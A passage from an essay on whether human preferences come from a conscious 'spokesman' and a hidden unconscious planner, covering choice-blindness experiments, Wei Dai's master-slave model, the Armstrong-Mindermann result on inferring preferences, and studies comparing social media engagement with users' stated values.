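The result was weaker with black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment, where 23 people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Some may have noticed a swap and forgotten it, since people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces, but others may have missed it. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor picked out later, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of hidden awareness. A supporter of Alexander could answer that U noticed and C didn't, and we can't tell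 which explanation is right from pupil widening alone.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on 50 people who were comparing answers written by AI, and they missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant then saw the rejected answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. But nine people who hadn't objected to a single swap could describe the trick afterwards. Some people probably do sincerely explain choices they never made, but the early experiments likely overstated how many.

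People can also be right about how they make choices. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how they had chosen between options that differed in several ways, such as homes or films, and compared their answers with computer models of the choices (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*). Accuracy varied a lot, but many participants were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

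### Mistakes without a planner

These experiments show that people can be wrong about why they did something. Alexander's model adds that the mistakes serve U, but the experiments provide almost no evidence either way. The split-brain patient gained no status by talking about a chicken shed, and U had no reason to hide the snow from him. He left it out because a surgeon had cut the connection between the hemispheres of his brain. Similarly, the people who explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen weren't protecting a reputation for compassion. A C that always has an answer ready might benefit U, but it would also benefit a person with no hidden motives.

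The mistakes would be evidence for a planner only if they leaned in a useful direction, and some do. Wegner notes that people feel more in control of successes than of failures, which is what a public relations agency would want. But he explains this without a planner. People imagine succeeding more often than failing, so success more often matches what they were just thinking. Depressed people, who think less about success, are less prone to this illusion of control.

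Swapping people's answers about their own morals would be a more direct test. Grassi and colleagues mention one such study, in which participants caught almost all the changes to their answers about misconduct like cheating in an exam. If U edits what C notices, people should let flattering changes pass more often than unflattering ones. If people just have a general tendency to make up explanations, there is no reason to expect that difference.

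### Two gaps in the model

If the job of the conscious mind (C) is to justify what the unconscious (U) does, C shouldn't criticize U. Yet people who are afraid of flying often say they know it is safe and their stupid brain panics anyway. Alexander admits this is a big gap. He suggests that C does less damage by confessing that it can't control a feeling than by seeming not to understand statistics, but he has no theory that predicts when C will criticize U.

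Yvain gave a fuller answer in a 2011 LessWrong post about desires that fit a person's self-image ("ego syntonic") and those that don't ("ego dystonic"). An astronaut says she loves space and worked hard to get there, while a heroin addict says he hates heroin but feels compelled to take it. Both want something badly, but only the addict's desire is shameful, and he can't hide it from himself if he takes heroin every day. So his unconscious presents the desire as a compulsion that attacks him from outside, which lets him get the heroin while other people see him as a victim.

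This account predicts that people will disown a desire when it is too shameful to admit and too obvious to deny. That fits a desire for heroin better than a fear of flying, which is only mildly embarrassing. Commenters also pointed out that people consciously pursue many goals that others disapprove of. Members of the same society may openly endorse egoism, utilitarianism or Christian ethics, which would be strange if the conscious mind held only socially acceptable values.

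Wegner's account explains the fear of flying more simply. People feel they willed something when it matches what they were just thinking. A nervous flyer has been thinking that planes are safe, so her panic seems to come from somewhere else, whether or not anyone would blame her for it.

The two accounts also differ on hearing voices. Alexander had worked briefly at a psychiatric hospital, where almost every day he met patients whose voices told them to kill people. He speculated that the brain presents its least acceptable thoughts as someone else's. One reader replied that people whose voices suggest going fishing probably don't end up in hospital. Wegner proposes that patients attribute thoughts to outsiders when the thoughts keep arriving unexpectedly, which would apply to harmless thoughts as well as violent ones.

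The other gap in Alexander's account is how U learns what C has understood. Suppose a man on a plane holds a device with a countdown timer and shouts political and religious slogans. Recognizing him as a threat takes language and conscious reasoning, but U produces the fear and racing heart that follow. If U reasons only over perceptions, it is unclear how C's conclusion reaches it.

The commenter pjeby, who helps people change their habits, didn't think this was a gap, because the perceptions that U reacts to can be remembered or imagined. On this view, a passenger who understands the slogans imagines an explosion, and U responds to the image. This is a good answer, but it gives C more power than the model does, where C can only talk. If C can frighten U by imagining an explosion, it should also be able to motivate U by imagining an exam result.

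### One mind, two or many

Some readers rejected the division itself. JanetK agreed that much mental activity is unconscious, but thought that a single mind does all of it and that only some of it reaches awareness. She had experienced akrasia but took it to show only that she was sometimes conflicted, and said she had never felt divided. Her not feeling divided is only weak evidence against the model, because if the model were true, C would take itself for the whole person. For the same reason, feeling divided, as Alexander seems to, isn't strong evidence for the model either.

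Another commenter thought that anyone good at introspection would find many conflicting goals, not just admirable ones. Alexander replied that he honestly believed he wanted to help people. The commenter then asked whether he didn't also believe that he wanted sex and status, since he had written the post. The question is fair, because a C that can describe U's motives in detail has already noticed most of what U is supposed to hide. The model can still hold if C knows about the motives in general but misses them in particular cases, and the SUV example requires only that.

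torekp had no objection to dividing the mind into conscious and unconscious parts, any more than to dividing anything into a category and everything else. The trouble starts when the unconscious becomes a second person, with coherent goals and clever plans, and the conscious mind becomes a little spokesman with one job. The experiments give some support to this complaint. They show a variety of processes that the person isn't aware of, but not that these processes work together toward sex, status and survival.

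timtyler thought that consciousness is mainly a filter for attention. Someone reading a book stops hearing background noise because it would be distracting, not because it would be embarrassing. He thought selective forgetting did much of the work of protecting a person's image, and did it better, because the mind can examine something before deciding to lose it.

Alexander tried to state how the two views' predictions differed. If consciousness exists to reflect on things, people's reasons for their decisions should always be correct, and their decisions usually logical. If it exists for public relations, the reasons should be only loosely connected to the decisions and often made up afterwards. timtyler protested that he had never denied that the mind does public relations, and xamdam objected that Alexander had made the rival view absolute.

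The evidence lies between Alexander's two extremes. Morris and colleagues found that people report their reasons too accurately for those reasons to play no part in their choices, though the choice-blindness experiments show that the reports are not always correct. Alexander does expect people to be fairly rational about neutral matters, so he could accept accurate reports about choosing a home. But then mistakes about faces and jam, which are just as neutral, don't support his view.

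Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, keeps the idea of conflict but drops the single hidden planner. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he describes the mind as many subagents with no simple hierarchy. They submit competing bids for action, much as in Alexander's 2021 theory of willpower. Some are "protectors", which block whatever once led to disaster. Akrasia is a disagreement in which some subagents think a new behavior would be better and others remain unconvinced.

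Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that refusing people was dangerous. One protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he has no time for himself, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Alexander's model would predict the same avoidance and excuse, but no part of Eric is plotting to look good. He doesn't notice what the protectors are doing because his conscious planning has no direct access to their goals.

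With enough protectors, Sotala could explain any behavior. He partly avoids torekp's complaint about little people, which might seem to apply to every protector, because a subagent can be very simple. One of his subagents is just a habit of reaching for the phone when bored.

His model also differs on what happens when someone does notice. If Eric remembers why refusing felt dangerous and sees that the danger has passed, the protectors can relax, and he may start saying no without much struggle. In Alexander's model, U's wants don't change when C thinks of biking. The driver might start biking, but only because continuing to drive would now have worse consequences for U.

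## What behavior reveals, and whose values count

If a person's stated goals and actual behavior come from different parts of the mind, anyone who wants to serve that person has to decide which part to serve. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai considered three things that people trying to extract human values might extract from his toy agent, and he saw problems with each.

If we treat the agent as a single individual, the master's values look like the true terminal values, and the slave's love of number theory is only a means to status. Any mind has subroutines with their own subgoals, and nobody counts those among its real preferences, so it isn't obvious why the slave should be an exception. Wei Dai made it one because the slave is conscious and the master isn't, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs things from day to day and might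 overthrow the master. For example, it could program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the master could delete the slave's altruism.

One could extract the slave's values alone. But the master rewrites these as circumstances change, so the same procedure might return an interest in number theory in one decade and in philanthropy in the next. Wei Dai wrote that this element of chance "seems wrong." One commenter didn't see why, since people fall in love partly by accident and, on reflection, still want the person they fell in love with.

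That answer works for values a person keeps, but the slave's values get replaced. Another commenter pointed out that if someone had extracted a boy's values and put them in charge permanently, he would be stuck with sweets, Xbox games and the belief that girls are icky. A third replied that this would have been good for the boy. He was glad to have outgrown such things, but for the person he had been fifteen years earlier the change was "tantamount to death." Both seem right, which makes it hard to choose the date at which the procedure should extract a person's values, since each version of the person endorses its own.

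The remaining option was a compromise between master and slave, treated as separate individuals. Wei Dai thought this came closest to Robin Hanson's view, but said he didn't really understand the case for it.

### What actions and words would reveal

In Wei Dai's model, the slave chooses both the actions and the words, so the two should mostly agree. Someone who watched the mathematician for a year and someone who interviewed him would both conclude that he loves number theory. To detect the master, they would have to follow the mathematician long enough to see his interests change in a way that seemed too useful to be a coincidence.

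Alexander gave U control of action and left C with speech. Together, the two posts imply that behavior reveals U's plan and statements reveal C's ideals, though neither Alexander nor Wei Dai drew this consequence for learning values. An observer who has both kinds of evidence will find that they conflict, and averaging over more data won't remove the conflict.

U's plan is also hard to infer from behavior, because U does some things for show. Someone who gives a dollar to a charity collector may care a little about children in Africa, or may give it because a dollar is enough to earn a good reputation.

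The beggar example shows what goes wrong. In the invented numbers used earlier, Alexander's man loses 2 by giving, 5 by openly refusing and 0.5 by crossing the street. Suppose an observer assumes that he is one agent who cares only about money, effort and the beggar's welfare. Let *v* be what it is worth to him that the beggar has the money. One day the beggar reaches him before he can cross, and he gives. The observer concludes that giving beats refusing, which by assumption costs nothing:

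*v* − 2 > 0, so *v* > 2

The next day he sees the beggar from a distance and crosses. Crossing must beat giving:

−0.5 > *v* − 2, so *v* < 1.5

No value of *v* satisfies both. The crossing alone should have made the observer suspicious, because a man who doesn't mind refusing could have walked straight past with less effort.

The observer can repair the model by adding a term, *r*, for how much the man dislikes refusing. The first condition becomes *v* > 2 − *r*, and for any *r* above 0.5, many values of *v* fit his behavior. With *r* = 5 and *v* = 0, the man cares nothing for the beggar but strongly dislikes refusing. With *r* = 1 and *v* = 1.2, he cares about the beggar quite a bit. Both men give when cornered and cross when they can. But if a charity offered to cover half of each gift, so that it cost only 1 to get the beggar the same money without meeting him, only the second man would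 accept.

An observer who knew the exact value of *r* still wouldn't know what it consists of. It could be damage to C's belief in its own compassion, or just the awkwardness of saying no.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is much worse than the beggar example suggests. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and has to infer a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π.

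For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs that always fit, and the drinker who says he wants to stop can illustrate them:

- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him drink whatever the reward function is.
- He is perfectly rational, and his reward function gives one point for whatever he in fact does and zero for everything else.
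- He wants the exact opposite of everything he does, and his planner always picks the worst available action.

The second pair resembles a very literal use of revealed preference. The Naive Theory, according to which he really wants to stop but something interferes, corresponds to a different pair with a more complicated planner. Every sensible pair also has a reversed counterpart. If a planner *p* with reward *R* fits his behavior, so does a planner that does the reverse of *p*, combined with −*R*.

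The usual solution is Occam's razor, or preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But one can build each of the three absurd pairs from the policy in a few short steps, so they are close to the minimum length. The reversed twin is only slightly longer than the original because it adds two minus signs, so preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's values from their negation.

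A sensible pair, however, has to contain a lot that isn't in the policy, including how large each bias is and where it applies. An example is why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The proof about the absurd pairs also depends on using a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no settled definition. Even with these gaps, someone would still have to explain why simplicity should favor the sensible pair.

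Watching the person in more environments doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what they would do in every environment. It does help in more familiar cases of ambiguity, where the observer can assume that the person acts optimally. Speech is also behavior, so asking the person about their values provides evidence only if the observer assumes that people tend to report their values correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and say that people must share some of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational.

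A commenter on Wei Dai's post had run into much the same problem. He proposed checking a physical object against every possible implementation of every possible utility function. Then he realized that he would have to include flawed implementations. Two different utility functions might then match the same object, and he would need a theory of which implementation was more flawed.

Alexander's model would be one such theory. Under it, the observer treats actions as U's attempt to get sex, status and survival, and statements as C's sincere beliefs. That assumption rules out the absurd pairs, but the observer now has two sets of values and still faces Wei Dai's question of whose values count.

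### Assumptions and interventions

Newer work narrows the problem by making stronger assumptions or by going beyond passive observation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields mostly assume that people maximize expected reward, and even then several reward functions can explain the same behavior. The assumption can still be good enough for a task like recommending travel routes, where people have little reason to deceive themselves about their preferences. The survey describes a project that inferred travelers' tastes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

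*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption by supposing that people make mistakes at first and improve while the observer watches. This fits a beginner at chess better than it fits akrasia, because inexperience doesn't explain why a student has put off revising for ten years.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) instead tries to reduce the number of values a machine must learn. Many values are means to others, as when someone values a flu vaccine because it prevents flu, so a machine that learned a person's basic values could work out most of the rest. This seems right about vaccines, but the same approach would treat number theory as a way for Wei Dai's mathematician to get status. The machine would then favor the master's values over the slave's without anyone having decided that it should.

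The most direct advance is *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), which considers a user who chooses repeatedly among options and misperceives how well they turn out. For example, if half the meals at a restaurant are good, a diner who remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good will think 70% of the meals are good. He will behave exactly like a diner with an accurate memory whose restaurant serves good meals 70% of the time, provided they start with the same beliefs and decide in the same way. Someone who sees only where they eat can't tell them apart, and in simulations three methods of classifying users did no better than chance.

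Confirmation bias differs because its distortion grows with the person's confidence. Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can expose it by forcing a run of failures. After a series of bad meals at a restaurant, an accurate diner stops going, while a biased one explains the meals away and keeps coming back. In one simulated setup, 16 failures in a row were enough to tell the two types apart about 95% of the time.

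Nobody has tried this on people, and Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures would drive real users away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. The guarantee also holds only if the user has the kind of bias the observer is testing for. With some fixed distortions, the observer learns nothing from forced failures. Still, the principle applies to the beggar example. It would be easy to tell the man why he seems to be crossing the street, and his reaction would help distinguish self-image from awkwardness as his motive.

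### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies already run a large version of this experiment, because they rank posts mainly by predicting what users will do with them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

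Overall, users liked the algorithm's picks slightly better than the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses. So people's behavior does differ from their stated preferences, at least on politics, though not by a huge amount.

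This fits the division between U and C only loosely, because nobody gains status by lingering over an angry tweet in private. A habit of attending to threats would explain the lingering as well as a plan would.

C's stated preferences in the study don't look very admirable either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had asked for. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. If users had been answering to impress the researchers, they would probably have rejected hostility toward both sides. But the pool was small and the algorithm had chosen half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

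*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined broader values, such as tradition and caring for others, among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The study compared the values users said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with those values, at −0.15.

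One possible reason is that people seem to reply partly to argue, and X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Among Democrats, the correlation with stated values was 0.41 for posts they shared, 0.25 for posts they liked and −0.07 for posts they replied to. Republicans showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a correlation just above zero for replies. These figures come from only 961 likes, shares and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested the explanation causally.

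The pattern fits poorly with the rule that actions reveal U and words reveal C, because choosing whom to follow is an action, yet it agrees with what people say they value. Signaling could explain why shared posts match so well, since a person's followers see them, but other people see replies too. A better distinction may be between what people choose deliberately and how they react to what they see.

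### Compromise with the unconscious

None of this settles which values should count. Wei Dai asked for an explanation of the compromise, and Hanson replied that the slave would hold values closer to the master's. The master then wouldn't have to keep changing them, and the slave could go on believing it was in control. The mathematician, for example, might admit from the start that he liked being admired, and be spared his sudden revelation. But hypocrisy is useful, because people want to associate with someone whose professed values are nobler than his real ones. A person at peace with himself would also be more honest with others, and would lose that advantage.

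Wei Dai then asked whether the slave would owe the master anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI with values the slave chose. Hanson found this hard to imagine. He said that neither part can function without the other, and that he had no reliable opinions about a complete redesign of the human mind. His answer is reasonable for minds, but it doesn't address the case Wei Dai cared about, in which the AI acts on the slave's chosen values and the human mind stays as it is.

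Kaj Sotala, who divides the mind into many subagents, has suggested a more practical reason to compromise. Fear or sexual arousal can put some subagents in charge for a while, and they may do things that the others undo once the mood passes. Principles that all the subagents can broadly accept would prevent this wasted effort. The argument holds even if the unconscious doesn't deserve anything, as long as the subagents stick to an agreement.

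Yudkowsky thought there was no one to compromise with. He took the master to be natural selection, which shaped human drives for an environment that no longer exists. He wrote that we are "slaves with dead masters," pushed around by leftover impulses that no longer form a plan. These impulses don't adapt when you find a way to resist them. He thought they mattered because they are part of the slave and no one could remove them, but he felt no obligation to treat them as a separate person.

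Wei Dai objected that he had meant the unconscious parts of a living brain, not evolution. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument, because those parts may only carry out routines that once served a purpose. Wei Dai had assumed that they pursue goals now. The master in his model has stable values and adjusts its strategy to satisfy them.

In 2011 Alexander took a position closer to Yudkowsky's in another LessWrong post, which answered Hanson and others who had criticized him for siding with the conscious mind in 2009. He argued that one should negotiate only with intelligent beings. Offering tornadoes fake villages to destroy in exchange for sparing real ones would be pointless. Foresters let some fires burn because they understand how fires spread, not because they want to be fair to the fire.

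Yvain tests whether a desire is a real preference by imagining buttons that would satisfy or remove it. Suppose he is on a diet and tempted by a cookie in front of him. If the cookie weren't there, he would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the store into his stomach. But he would not hesitate to press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. By this test, the boy has a real preference, while the dieter has only a tendency to want cookies when he sees them.

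A commenter replied that someone who wants heroin invents new ways to get it instead of just repeating what worked before, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal. Another said he would press a button that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved, but he wouldn't press one that removed his wish for peace on earth. A third hated his own procrastination but in effect refused to press the green button, because he avoided trying the cures he read about for fear that they might work.

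These replies show that the test measures two separate things: whether a person keeps pursuing something when circumstances change, and whether he protects his desire for it. The heroin user keeps pursuing heroin, as he would with a real preference, but if he would gladly press the button, he doesn't protect the desire. The procrastinator does seem to protect his. Alexander's distinction between tendencies and preferences may hold for cookies but fail for stronger or more settled desires.

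The test has another weakness if one takes the 2010 model seriously. Nobody has pressed any of these buttons, so Alexander is predicting what he would do. In his model, such predictions come from C, which has every reason to believe that it would choose the diet, but U would control the hand that presses the button.

The 2011 argument conflicts more seriously with the 2010 model, in which U plans ahead. For example, U gives a stranger a token sum now so that C will be more convincing later. Something that only reacts to cookies and rewards can't do that. If U really can trade a dollar today for a better reputation next year, then one could bargain with it, and Hanson's proposal deserves a better answer than the tornado comparison.

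Alexander could keep part of the 2010 model by treating U's plan as shorthand. In the same 2011 post, he says that he predicts the computer player in the game Civilization IV by assuming it wants to win, although it only executes code. Past rewards might likewise have trained people to give when others are looking, without any part of them calculating anything. The model would still predict a good deal of behavior, but it would fail in new circumstances, and people would have no more reason to honor U's "goals" than the computer player's.

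A machine that learned from behavior would watch the dieter eat cookies, wrongly infer that he wants them, and press the red button on his behalf. A feed that shows more angry politics to people who reply to angry politics does something similar.

A machine that took instructions would favor the conscious mind. Alexander argued elsewhere in 2011 that approving of an action is a weak motive, strong enough to make people announce that they will learn Swahili but too weak to make them study it. If powerful machines carried out whatever people typed, people would only have to state their goals, and he thought the conscious mind would have won outright. This corresponds to the slave in Wei Dai's model switching on its altruistic AI, though the slave would still be acting on whatever values it happened to hold that day.
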